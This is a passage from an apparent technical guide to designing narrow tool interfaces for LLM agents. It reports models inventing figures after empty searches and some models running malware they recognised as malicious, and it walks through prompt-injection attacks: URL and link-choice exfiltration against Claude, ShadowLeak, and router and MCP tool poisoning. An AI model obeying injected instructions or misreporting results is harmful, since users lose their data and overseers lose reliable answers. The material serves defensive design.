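The authors are affiliated with Monid. The results reflect badly on the vendors behind Monid, but they also support using the kind of validating intermediary that Monid provides. The sample wasn't random, since it included only read-only services that cost at most two cents per call.

Some error messages would also help a model correct its call more than others. Monid's validator named the faulty parameter and listed its allowed values, such as "1-10" and "11-50" for company size. All 14 rejections that the researchers attribute to vendors said only that the input was invalid. In the shop, "register must be EU, UK or US" would let the model fix the call in one step, while "invalid input" would not tell it which argument was wrong. A validator can produce the more useful message only if the schema lists the allowed values.

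Even Monid's validator missed some errors. When the researchers added a parameter that wasn't in the schema, one of five endpoints rejected it and the other four returned normal results. A misspelt parameter name can therefore be silently ignored, just as a malformed value can. In the shop's definition, `additionalProperties: false` prevents this if something enforces it.

### What twelve models wrote

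To see whether models make these mistakes themselves, Li and colleagues gave twelve models three filters from a people-search service: department, seniority and email status. The schema defined all three as plain strings. The descriptions of seniority and email status listed the accepted values, but the description of department gave only one of about 18, "executive". For department, the service accepts "hr" but not "human_resources", and "support" but not "customer_service".

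The researchers chose requests in ordinary English whose obvious wording wasn't one of the accepted values. With the department filter, all 88 attempts failed silently. With the two filters whose values the description listed, only 9 of 178 did. When asked for people with "verified" addresses, the models correctly sent "valid" in all 23 calls. When asked for vice presidents, they sent "executive" in 20 of 22, which was also correct. This service returns nothing for "vp", but the service in the first example requires it, so a model can't rely on what it has learned from one vendor when it calls another.

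When the researchers then put the accepted departments in an enum and changed nothing else, failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The paper concludes that adding a line to the schema fixes the problem without a better model.

This experiment changes two things at once, because an enum both tells the model what the values are and lets software check them. Most of the improvement probably came from telling the model. Models had already done well with the other two filters when the values were in prose, and adding an enum there reduced failures only from 9 of 178 to 1 of 176. A sentence listing all the departments might have worked almost as well. But an enum also lets software catch the remaining errors. Across all three filters, 3 of 395 calls still contained a value outside the enum, which constrained decoding would have prevented.

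The 88 failures also don't represent an everyday error rate. The obvious word sometimes works, and the researchers used one such case, "marketing", as a control. A call that returns rows also doesn't always answer the question. None of the department values that the researchers discovered means engineering, so a model asked for engineers has to choose something like "it" or "product". With an enum, the call then returns people from another department instead of an empty result.

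Some models also filled in parameters whose values they couldn't know. The researchers at first showed the models all 20 of the service's parameters. One was a pagination cursor, a code that the service issues with one page of results so that the caller can request the next. A model making its first request has no such code, yet two models supplied an unknowable value in all 125 of their calls, while five others never did. Another model put an asterisk in every field it could see, apparently as a wildcard, although the documentation doesn't mention that symbol. The models used an average of 5.4 parameters for tasks that needed three. To keep these errors out of the main experiment, the researchers reduced the tool to the three relevant filters.

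*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a milder form of this in older models, which set optional parameters the user hadn't mentioned, such as a limit on the number of results. Such a call usually succeeds but returns less than it should. If `check_recall` had an optional purchase date, a model that made up a date could exclude the recall the customer needed to hear about. The best protection is to leave out parameters the task doesn't need.

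### What users were told

Li and colleagues next ran each call, returned the real response to the model and allowed up to four turns before the final answer. Of 192 such runs, 94 ended with a response containing no rows. Some of the questions were about groups that clearly exist, such as people who work in engineering at US companies.

In 41% of the 94 runs, the model gave a false negative, telling the user that something was absent when the data didn't show that it was. In 28%, it did so without any hedge. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies", and others consisted only of the digit 0. In another 12%, the model invented a figure. After a search that returned nothing, one model answered that about 120,000 people work in human resources at US companies, without telling the user that the number didn't come from the database.

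Most answers did contain a hedge, for example that the database might be incomplete or that the filter might need a different value. Results also varied widely between models. One model claimed in nine of ten runs that the data did not exist. Another invented a figure in eight of its runs, which would be most of the roughly 11 cases in the experiment, so testing different models could have produced a much lower rate of invented figures.

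A separate language model classified the answers. It was told that the zero came from a vocabulary mismatch and not from a real absence, which may have made it stricter with borderline answers. The control runs ease this concern, since the models didn't claim absence when the search returned real rows.

Models retried with another value in 11 of the 94 runs, and none of the retries found the data. One model tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", when the accepted value was "it". Trying synonyms is reasonable when the first word is nearly right, but "it" is not a synonym for security. Another model removed the filter and received 42,619,384 rows. If it had reported that number as the count of engineers, it would have created a silent drop of its own.

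If the shop's code turned the empty list into `false`, as it might for an offline register, the result would give the model no reason to hedge its answer.

### When an example is enough

The other two of the three vendors in the model experiments produced no silent empty results in 355 tool calls. For the car-listing service, the closed wording "used or new" kept models from inventing values. The other vendor has a language parameter whose description gives no values. Full names such as "English" return nothing, but every model sent codes such as "en" and "fr" without being told, because these codes are a public standard that models know from training. Leaving out the list is dangerous when the model can't guess the allowed values.

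The sample tool in OpenAI's guide to function calling is a harmless case of the same pattern. Its function `get_horoscope` takes a free-text `sign`, described as "An astrological sign like Taurus or Aquarius". The description names only two of the twelve signs, but any current model knows the other ten. The sample code returns the same prediction for every sign, so an invalid value such as "Penguin" would also get a horoscope and no error. The guide could have used an enum for the sign, as it does for temperature units.

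Examples are more useful for showing a format than for specifying a fixed set of values. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) reports that models often wrote "Paris" where a weather tool expected a city and a country. After the researchers told the models to copy the format of the documented examples, they wrote "Paris, France", and validation errors fell considerably. One example can show that a country follows the city, but it can't show which 18 departments a particular company recognises.

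### Do other studies agree?

Independent studies mostly agree that models miss rules written in prose, but how often they do so depends heavily on the rule. Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, put format rules in parameter descriptions and checked whether the arguments followed them. None of the models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, passed 80% of the 750 cases. This appears at first to conflict with the 9 failures in 178 that Li and colleagues found when the description listed the values.

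However, Skripko tested rules such as writing a sentence with a set number of commas, which is harder than choosing a word from a list. He also removed rules and tasks that were easy for models, and told the models never to ask for clarification. His result therefore doesn't show that models fail to follow one rule in five in ordinary use.

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) compares prose with schemas most directly. Both versions were generated from the same source, so the model received the same information either way. With schemas, the average number of invalid calls per run fell from 5.39 to 3.72, but the number of valid calls that did nothing useful for the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Together with calls that failed when the tool ran, these add up to 6.86 errors per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas, so the schemas seem to have changed the kind of error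 more than the number.

That study tested a single, very small model that completed none of its tasks, so it can't show what a schema does for a capable model. The model failed even when its calls were valid, so the study's finding that detailed error messages brought no benefit is weak evidence against listing the legal values in an error.

Some newer evidence suggests that descriptions often matter less than this section has implied. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote tool definitions without changing the available actions. Removing the descriptions left models close to their normal scores. Combining all the functions of a domain into one tool lowered scores by a median of 19 percentage points. Making models look up the tools before using them lowered many models' scores even more, and one small model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 77% to 7%.

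These results are compatible with those of *SilentProbe*. If models do equally well without the descriptions, the names and the rest of the schema must already contain what the models need. The department filter failed because the accepted values appeared nowhere. Developers therefore have more reason to check for missing information than to polish every description.

Even a complete list wouldn't prevent every error, since a valid value can still be wrong. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a model asked about Australia sent "US" as the region.

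### Repairing a tool that someone else runs

The shop can't change the schema of an outside register, but it can write its own definition of `check_recall` with an enum and translate each value into the form the register accepts. The enum can then list "UK" even if the register uses "GB" or a number. The translation code can also reject any other value with a message that lists the three options.

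Whoever writes an enum still has to find out which values the register accepts. The register's description may be wrong, and an enum copied from it would then enforce the error. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 gave the wrong meaning for a parameter. Another 3,093 did not describe what the tool returns.

Developers can test the values instead. Li and colleagues advise repeating an empty search without the filter. If the unfiltered search returns records, however, it is still unclear whether no records matched the filter or the service didn't recognize it. A better test uses a case with a known answer, as their three-request comparison does. The shop could look up a product that is certainly under recall in the UK. If the register returns nothing, the fault lies in the request or the service, and later empty results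 from the same lookup can't count as evidence that a product is safe. Such tests are cheap, since the whole *SilentProbe* study cost less than eight dollars.

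## Why is a narrow tool easier to guard than one that can send any HTTP request?

If the shop gave the assistant the general `http_request` tool instead, it wouldn't have to write an enum or translate its values. But its guard, the code that decides whether a call may run, would be much harder to write.

For `check_recall`, the guard checks whether "UK" is one of the three registers and whether KT-204 is in the catalogue. If both are true, the call can run, because the developers fixed the rest of the request when they wrote the tool. For `http_request`, the guard receives a request of any kind and has to predict its effects:

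| Part of the request | Guarding `check_recall` | Guarding `http_request` |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Fixed | Will this server change anything when it receives this method? |
| Host | One of three that the developers chose | Who runs it, and which machine does the name lead to? |
| Path | Built from two checked arguments | What will the server do with it, and does it contain private data? |
| Headers | Fixed | Do they contain a key, and should this host have it? |
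| Body | None | Does it contain private data or a command? |
| Redirects | Refused | Is every further address acceptable too? |

A guard can't always tell from an HTTP request whether it will change anything. By convention, GET requests only read data, so a guard might allow them and block everything else. But whoever wrote the server decides what a GET request does, and some sites unsubscribe a customer as soon as anyone opens a link.

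A guard that checks only the first address can also approve a request without knowing where it will end up, because a server may answer with a redirect, which tells the program to fetch a different address. Name resolution, the step that turns a host name into a machine's numeric address, causes a similar problem. The owner of a name controls that number and can change it quickly, so the guard might look up the name and find a harmless public machine, and the program might look it up a moment later and reach another one. Developers can prevent both problems by looking up the name once, checking the number, connecting to that same number and repeating the process for every redirect, but this takes a lot of careful code even when the tool is needed only for a simple question.

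### When the assistant has access that the attacker lacks

The destination of a request matters because the shop's application can reach machines that outsiders can't. The application may share an internal network with the stock database, or with an administration page that has no password because only staff can open it. A cloud server often has an internal address where programs running on that server can get temporary access keys.

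In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch an address it should not. Here the attacker could be a customer who types the address into the chat, or the author of a web page that tells the assistant to open it. The request comes from the shop's own machine, so a firewall that blocks outsiders lets it through. Some cloud providers protect their internal address by requiring a special header, which stops an attacker who controls only the address. But `http_request` also lets the model write the headers, so an attacker could get it to add the required one.

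Server-side request forgery is one case of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its own authority. That authority can come from the program's position in a network, as above, or from the account it uses. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes security guidance, gives an example in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. A tool should read only the current user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everyone's. If the model requests another user's file, the document server returns it because the account has permission to open it. OWASP advises developers to have the tool act with the current user's permissions, and to have the document server check each request instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed.

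An attacker can trick the assistant into misusing `check_recall` too, but gains only the ability to look up recalls.

A narrow tool can also keep the shop's credentials hidden from the model. Suppose the UK register requires an API key, a secret string that identifies the shop. The code behind `check_recall` can add the key after the model has written its two arguments, so the key never enters the prompt. With `http_request`, the model writes the headers, and the simplest way to let it use the register is to put the key in the prompt. A customer could then try to persuade the assistant to reveal it. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary of OWASP's newest list, developers should assume that outsiders can discover anything in the model's context.

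The code behind `http_request` could add the key instead, but it would need a list of hosts allowed to receive the key, and it would have to drop the key whenever a redirect led to another host. The shop would then be writing separate rules for each service, which is much of the work of writing narrow tools.

Even a key inside a tool should have limited permissions, in case the tool has a bug. In a ReversingLabs article on the OWASP list, Dave Hayes of the identity-software company FusionAuth recommends credentials that reach only what the agent needs, expire quickly and can be revoked. For the recall register, a key that can only read recalls is enough.

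### How much data can one call carry?

An attacker who controls the model may want to send private data out of the conversation. The number of possible calls limits how much data each call can carry. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so a choice between two options carries at most one bit.

With three registers and 50,000 catalogued products, `check_recall` has

3 × 50,000 = 150,000 possible calls, and log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits per call.

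Now take a web address with 2,000 characters that the model can choose freely from 64 symbols. Each character carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so the address carries

2,000 × 6 = 12,000 bits.

That is as much as about 700 recall lookups. At eight bits per character, it is enough for 1,500 characters of ordinary text, which could include a customer's name, home address and recent orders. The request body could hold far more.

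However, where the data can go matters more than the number of bits. If the shop allowed each customer 100 lookups a day, a hijacked model could still encode about 215 characters of text in its choice of products and registers. But those lookups would go to the registers, so the attacker would need access to the registers' logs or the shop's to decode the message. With `http_request`, the attacker can name their own server as the recipient and read the data there.

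OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can obtain private data just by getting the model to load a web address with the data attached to the end. Websites receive the full address of every page a visitor requests, and commonly log it. The application may load the address in the background, for instance as an image, so the user may never notice.

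### How fetch tools restrict addresses

Companies that offer ready-made tools for reading web pages have narrowed them to prevent this kind of leak. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude may fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the user's messages, in results from the developer's own tools, or in earlier search and fetch results. If a malicious page contains instructions to add the customer's name to an address and open it, the tool blocks the request because the new address hasn't appeared before. The tool also rejects addresses over 250 characters, so by the calculation above, one address can carry at most 1,500 bits.

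An attacker may be able to get around this rule by putting many addresses into the conversation and seeing which ones the model opens. Ayush Paul did this to Claude's chat application in 2026 (Willison, 2026). Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the assistant that it had to spell out the user's name, letter by letter, to find the user's profile. Each link led to a page with more links. The model never composed an address itself, but the links it chose revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the website. The site showed this trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the page would probably have seen nothing wrong.

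One choice among 26 letters carries only 4.7 bits, much less than a recall lookup can. The attack worked because the attacker had written the list of options and received the requests. A closed list is therefore a useful protection only if someone trustworthy writes it.

Willison reports that Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally, and that it has since stopped the tool from following links in pages it fetches. The documentation described above predates that fix and still lists such links as allowed. Developers who use the tool in their own applications should test whether their version follows such links.

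Results from the developer's tools can cause a similar problem. If the shop had a tool that returned customer reviews, an attacker could fill a review with links. Willison (2025) had hoped that the software would accept only addresses from the user's prompts, but found that the rule was looser. Anthropic now offers a setting that makes the fetch tool refuse addresses that have appeared only in results from the developer's tools.

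Developers can also give Anthropic's tool a list of permitted domains, which helps when the task needs only a few sites, such as the three recall registers. But Anthropic warns that a different domain spelled with a Cyrillic "а" can look identical to amazon.com, and recommends using only ASCII characters in the list. It also says that some risk remains, and advises against using the tool where Claude handles untrusted text alongside sensitive data.

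OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites for ChatGPT and found it insufficient. An address on a trusted site may redirect the request to an attacker's server. Ordinary users also visit far more sites than any list contains, and if they see frequent warnings, they learn to click through without reading. OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an index of public web pages, which a crawler builds without access to any user's conversations. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it automatically. Otherwise, it tries another site or shows the user a warning. An address that ends with one customer's name and order number is unlikely to be in the index.

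This check blocks newly composed addresses, but data can still leak through the model's choice among existing ones. An attacker could publish 26 pages, one for each letter, wait until the crawler had indexed them and have the model open them in an order that spells a word. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an article on a security blog, suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes or refusing to fetch the same address twice in a session. The attacker could still leak the name "Anna", but would need a separate set of pages for each letter position, because the second "n" couldn't reuse the page for the first.

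Some of OpenAI's products also check what a request would send. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes how they detect when a request would pass information from the conversation to a third party. The product then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

These restrictions suit a tool that reads web pages for the public, where the developer can't predict which pages people will need. But a recall lookup has only three destinations. OpenAI's index might not contain the results page for KT-204, in which case the rule would block or delay a legitimate lookup.

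Private data can also leak through link previews, even without the fetch tool. The security company PromptArmor points out that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram create these previews by requesting the linked page before anyone clicks. If a hijacked model writes a link with private data in the address, the app sends that data to the linked site as soon as the message appears. The shop should turn off automatic previews and images for addresses that its assistant writes, or allow them only for its own site.

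### The test with single-purpose tools

Narrow tools have failed in at least one experiment. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to make models install malware on a test machine. They first gave 18 models access to a terminal, which can run any command. Some malicious instructions came directly from the user, and others were hidden in a document the model retrieved. In a third arrangement, one model read the document and passed the request to a second model, which had the terminal.

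The direct instructions worked on 17 of the 18 models, the hidden ones on 15, and the requests from another model on all 18. The researchers tried six prompts up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if any attempt succeeded, so a model that usually refused could still count as vulnerable. In the direct attack, five models ran the malware even though they had identified the request as malicious.

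The researchers then replaced the terminal with a tool that was supposed to run only `ping`, a program that checks whether another machine responds. They tested three models, GPT-4.1, Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Flash, using the prompts that had worked best before. The malicious instructions were to write an address, a semicolon and a second command. A semicolon separates commands on a Linux command line, so the second command ran as well.

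| How the instructions arrived | Tool for `ping` | Tool for `find` |
|---|---|---|
| From the user | All three models ran the malicious command | All three ran it |
| In a retrieved document | All three ran it | All three ran it |
| From another model | None ran it | All three ran it |

In the arrangement with two models, the second model copied only the address into the `ping` tool. `find`, which searches for files, lacked this protection because it has an option that runs another program on each file it finds. An attacker can therefore use the tool as intended and still run a command.

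Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't limited to tools with broad access. But their `ping` tool wasn't really narrow, because it passed free text straight to a command line. Code that accepted only a valid numeric address, and passed it to `ping` without using a command line, would have rejected the semicolon. They tested only three models and gave no success rates for this part, so the paper shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

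The shop's tool could have the same flaw. If the code behind `check_recall` didn't compare `product_id` with the catalogue, a hijacked model could write 2,000 characters in that field and send the register 12,000 bits, as many as a long web address could carry. An optional `comment` field would have the same effect. The risk depends on who receives the text. A register run by a public authority probably wouldn't exploit it, but the operator of an unknown MCP server might.

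Such an operator can also ask for the data openly. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes this attack, in which a malicious tool defines a parameter it doesn't need and the model fills it in. If an outside version of `check_recall` had a `customer_email` parameter, the assistant might supply the address without being told to. The shop can prevent this by showing the model its own two-parameter definition instead.

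Some tools need free text. A tool that passes a customer's complaint to the shop's staff can't offer a fixed list of complaints. The developers can still fix the recipient, limit the length and make sure no program treats the text as a command.

### OWASP's advice on open-ended tools

OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for the weakness that lets a model's mistaken or manipulated output cause damage. It traces this to tools with unnecessary functions, permissions that are too broad, and actions that nobody has to approve. In its main example, an assistant summarises a user's email with a tool that can also send messages. An attacker sends the user an email that gets the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developers could have prevented the leak by using a tool that only reads mail, using a login that only allows reading, or requiring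 the user to press "send".

OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools where possible, such as those that run a shell command or fetch a URL. If an application has to write a file, a tool that only writes files is safer than one that can run any command. An application that doesn't need to fetch web pages shouldn't have a tool for it. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, on Android Developers, similarly recommends simple tools that each do one specific thing.

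Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the new edition of OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications (OWASP, 2026). Votes by security practitioners determined three quarters of the ranking, and the rest came from the 6,639 of 7,714 recorded incidents that had enough detail to classify. The ranking is good evidence that excessive agency causes real problems, but it doesn't show how much narrow tools help, because OWASP didn't compare applications with and without them.

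Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an AI system with fewer powers is also less able to find and repair its own security gaps. That may be a fair concern for an agent that maintains software. But an AI shop assistant doesn't need to repair the shop's systems, so limiting its powers doesn't reduce security.

Adding `check_recall` doesn't follow OWASP's advice if `http_request` stays available. A hijacked model would use the broader tool, and even a model that nobody has attacked may call it instead of `check_recall`.

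### Harm from valid calls

A narrow tool can also do serious damage with valid arguments. If the assistant had `issue_refund(order_id)`, the guard could check the tool's only argument, but a hijacked model could still refund every order the customer has ever placed. A general tool that could only read public web pages might be safer.

A narrow tool is easier to guard because its name identifies the action. For a refund tool, the developers can write a rule that allows one refund per order and sends any refund above £50 to a member of staff. With a general tool such as `http_request`, the guard would first have to identify which POST requests were refunds, and the developers would have to give it the address and request format of every payment service the model might use.

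The permissions behind the tool need the same limits as the tool itself. The company Fidelis Security describes a support bot that should only look up orders but can also issue refunds, because its access token allows both.

Harmless calls can also combine into a harmful sequence. Suppose the assistant can read a customer's order history and post product reviews for them. An injected instruction could make the model read the customer's home address and publish it in a review. A guard that examines one call at a time would approve both steps, because each is legitimate on its own. According to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI*, OWASP's separate list for agents includes the unsafe chaining of legitimate tools.

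The guard therefore needs to keep a record of earlier calls. It could require the customer's approval for any public post once the conversation contains private data. To apply this rule, the developers label each tool by whether it reads private data, reads untrusted text or sends information to others. Willison calls the combination of all three the "lethal trifecta". These labels are easy to assign to narrow tools. `http_request` would need at least the last two labels, and all three if it could reach customer records, so a strict rule would require approval at almost every step.

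A tool's result can also direct the model to another tool. In an attack that Zhang and colleagues call tool transfer, the first tool does no harm itself but returns a message saying that it is no longer available and naming a replacement, which carries out the attack. The `recalled` field can't carry such a message because it has no room for text.

### Restricting a general tool from outside

A shop that wants the flexibility of `http_request` could send the tool's traffic through an outbound proxy, a server that checks each connection before it leaves the network. Fidelis Security recommends running tools in an isolated environment with a list of permitted destinations. If the proxy allowed connections only to the three registers, a hijacked model couldn't send data to an attacker's server or open the shop's administration page. The proxy would also block a redirect to any other host, because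 following it would need a new connection.

Limiting requests to a list of approved hosts removes much of the danger, but the proxy may not be able to check the rest of each request. Most web traffic is encrypted, so unless the proxy decrypts it, it can usually read the host but not the method, path, headers or body. If the list includes a site where anyone can open an account, the model could send private data to an attacker's account there, and a proxy that checks only the host would allow it.

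The shop's proxy also can't check requests from a fetch tool that an AI company runs on its own servers, because that traffic doesn't pass through the proxy. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability*, the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT used instructions hidden in emails to leak data. The researchers who reported the flaw to OpenAI said the attack left no network-level evidence, which made it almost impossible for a business customer to detect.

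The shop could have its proxy decrypt the traffic, allow only GET requests for recall pages, check the product number against the catalogue and add the API key. This would be about as safe as `check_recall`, but the developers would have written the same checks in another place, and the model would still have to write a correct web address for each register. A proxy is more useful as a second layer behind `check_recall`. If it lets the tool's code connect only to the three registers, a bug in that code can't give an attacker access to the rest of the shop's network.

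## What do narrow tools cost, and do models choose them when broader ones are available?

If the shop gives up `http_request`, it needs a narrow tool for each kind of task. Besides `check_recall`, the assistant might need tools to find an order, check stock and start a return. Each tool's definition takes up space in the prompt and gives the model one more option to choose from.

Tool descriptions can take up considerable space in a model's context. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 200 tokens per description, so 100 tools would use 20,000 tokens before the model reached the customer's question. Many real definitions are longer. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 950 each.

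### How many tools are too many?

OpenAI advises developers to aim for fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, but calls this a soft suggestion and tells them to test different numbers. Published measurements support keeping the number small, but none shows a sharp drop at 20.

In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model every tool at once. It chose the right one 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% of the time from 640. Larger tool sets also made models more likely to call no tool, which happened in 19% of responses, up from 8%. A shop's AI assistant that called no tool might answer a question about a product recall from memory.

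Patel and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They added tool definitions from unrelated subjects until each prompt contained 128, and accuracy with ordinary JSON calls fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points across 14 models. With 31 questions per condition, that is less than one question per model. Models probably find unrelated tools easy to ignore. According to *The 99% Success Paradox*, models most often choose wrongly when tools have similar names, so a model may confuse `check_return` with `check_refund` more often than it confuses either with a weather tool.

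Developers can reduce the number of tools without making any of them much broader. For example, `check_recall` uses one enum to cover three registers, which would otherwise need three tools with almost identical definitions. OpenAI also recommends combining functions that always run one after the other. But the combined operations should be closely related, because Liu and colleagues found in the tests described earlier that merging a whole domain into one tool lowered scores.

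### Tool search and namespaces

With tool search, the application leaves most tool definitions out of the prompt and gives the model a tool to search for the ones it needs. The software adds the matching definitions to the prompt, and the model calls one of those tools as usual. In OpenAI's version, developers can also group tools into namespaces such as `billing` or `shipping`. A short description of each namespace helps the model decide what to load, and a longer description of each function explains how to use it.

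Several coding agents already load some tool definitions only when needed. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), Claude Code initially loads only a core subset of its 43 tools. Hermes switches to search when the definitions of outside tools would fill more than 10% of the context window. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that loading every MCP definition at startup used 40% of the context budget, and loading them on demand reduced this to under 5%.

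Li and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud used software to suggest 15 tools to the model for each request. The average time to select a tool fell from 55.7 seconds to 6.2, and token use fell from about 506,000 to 21,000. When the software searched 3,616 tools, its suggestions included the right one 98.2% of the time, but the model chose correctly only 81.6% of the time, so most errors happened after the search had succeeded.

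A shorter list might prevent some of them. Repantis and colleagues measure how much better a search does than chance. If exactly one of N tools is right, a random list of K tools includes it with probability K/N, and the score is

log₂(observed success rate ÷ (K/N)).

Each additional bit means that the search is twice as good relative to chance. With 370 functions from BFCL, a fixed list of 50 included the right one 90.8% of the time. A method that adjusted the length of the list to each question achieved 90.3% with an average of only 7.4 functions:

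log₂(0.908 ÷ (50/370)) ≈ 2.7 bits, and log₂(0.903 ÷ (7.4/370)) ≈ 5.5 bits.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time from adjusted lists and 87.1% of the time from lists of five. But a short list can leave out the right tool. On a benchmark with 3,251 tools, the adjusted lists included it 61.9% of the time, compared with 64.7% for lists of five. Searching also gets harder as the collection grows, and *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports that every method it compared did worse with 8,000 tools than with 4,000.

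A shop with a dozen tools doesn't need any of this. If it did use tool search, it should still load `check_recall` from the start. Otherwise a failed search could leave the model with no way to check recalls except `http_request`.

### Code mode

Code mode is a form of the programmatic tool calling described earlier. The model writes a script that calls the tools from inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access. The model is often given only two tools, one that searches for functions and one that runs code. Cloudflare and Anthropic both offer versions of this.

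Suppose a member of staff asks which of the shop's 200 kettles are under recall in the UK. With ordinary function calling, the model would have to write 200 calls and read 200 results. In code mode, it could write:

```python
for product_id in kettles:
    recalled = check_recall(product_id, "UK")["recalled"]
    if recalled is not False:
        print(product_id, recalled)
```

The results stay in the sandbox, and only the printed lines reach the model. This script prints the unknown results as well as the recalls. If it used `if recalled:` instead, Python would skip nulls as though they were false and leave them out of the model's input.

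Proponents say that code mode saves tokens and time. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, found significant savings of both in tests on ten MCP servers. In Patel and colleagues' tests, 13 of 14 models finished chains of dependent calls faster with scripts, usually in about half the time. Scripts saved tokens only when a task needed more than about 26 calls, because the instructions for writing them also use tokens, so they wouldn't save any on a customer's question about one kettle. Patel and colleagues' test functions returned the model's own arguments instead of real data, so the study doesn't show how well the scripts handle real results.

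However, code mode makes calls harder to control. With ordinary function calling, the shop can let `check_recall` run freely and require approval for `issue_refund`. In code mode, both calls may be inside a program that the application receives as a single call to a tool named `execute`. *DADL* (2026) points out that a guard then has to analyse code instead of comparing arguments with a schema, and that a list of permitted tool names no longer protects anything. The shop would need to check each call as it leaves the sandbox.

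Felendler and colleagues identify 16 classes of attack on code mode. Text from a tool's result or error message can influence the next program the model writes, so an injected instruction may end up being run as code. They recommend using a locked-down sandbox and checking both the code before it runs and the results. Network access matters most for the shop, because if the sandbox can reach the open internet, the model can write its own web requests, which in effect gives it `http_request` again.

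### A comparison of plain MCP, routing and code mode

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, compared ways of giving a model many MCP tools. In plain MCP, the model sees every definition and result. A router is a smaller model that chooses a few tools before the main model starts. Rai tested both, along with code mode and a combination of router and code mode, on 119 tasks in a simulated workplace with 42 tools. Each cell gives the success rate, the average number of tokens per task and the median time:

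| Model | Plain MCP | Router | Code mode | Router and code mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7%; 26,602; 4.9 s | 82.4%; 15,099; 5.0 s | 99.2%; 4,362; 3.6 s | 98.3%; 5,703; 4.7 s |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6%; 16,779; 5.7 s | 86.6%; 10,439; 7.0 s | 89.1%; 5,112; 6.4 s | 93.3%; 3,921; 8.1 s |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1%; 74,608; 6.2 s | 56.3%; 35,547; 6.1 s | 55.5%; 7,553; 4.6 s | 67.2%; 9,867; 5.3 s |

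Code mode used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than plain MCP. Its advantage on a combined measure of success, tokens and time was statistically clear for Qwen and Nemotron but not for Gemma. Rai had expected a router to improve code mode further, but the results didn't confirm this, even after a second set of 119 tasks.

The gap widened with more tools. In a small test of ten tasks with the Qwen model, plain MCP used about 148,000 tokens per task with 200 tools, while code mode used about 7,800. With 2,000 tools, their definitions no longer fit in the context window, so plain MCP failed every task, while code mode completed nine of ten.

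Describing what each tool returns also made a large difference. Without that description, success in code mode fell from 89.1% to 66.4% for Gemma and from 55.5% to 16.0% for Nemotron. The model has to write code that reads a result before it has seen one, so it needs to know field names such as `recalled`. All of these results come from fairly small models, simulated tools that respond instantly and only 21 task templates.

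Rai also reports security tests, which he labels exploratory. He put injected instructions into tool results for one model and six tasks, with 108 runs per setup. The attack succeeded in 16 runs with plain MCP, 10 with code mode and none with the router and code mode combined. The difference between plain MCP and code mode could be due to chance. No attack succeeded with the router because it exposed only about 2.4 tools per task, and these usually didn't include the attacker's target. Rai wrote both the attacks and the defence.

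Attackers can also target the router. Rai added a malicious tool whose description said that the model should select it for every task. A general language model acting as the router included the tool in all 39 tasks, while a router trained to score each tool separately included it in 62% of them. The general model never included the tool when it had either of two milder descriptions. Rai concludes that developers shouldn't treat a router's choice as permission to use a tool.

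### Do models choose the narrower tool?

A shop might keep `http_request` for unusual questions and expect the model to use `check_recall` for ordinary ones. That would follow least privilege (the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs) only if the model chose the right tool each time.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how often models choose narrow tools when broader ones are available. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, education and healthcare. Each gives the model one task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. In one scenario, a user wants the model to raise a request limit on a test system. Its tools include `update_staging_env_var`, which changes a setting on that system, and `admin_api_config_override`, which bypasses the normal checks.

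Any of the six tools can complete the task alone, so a model never needs the higher privileges. Two language models checked this for every scenario, and human reviewers then discarded unsuitable cases. The tool descriptions are neutral, without words such as "dangerous" or "recommended".

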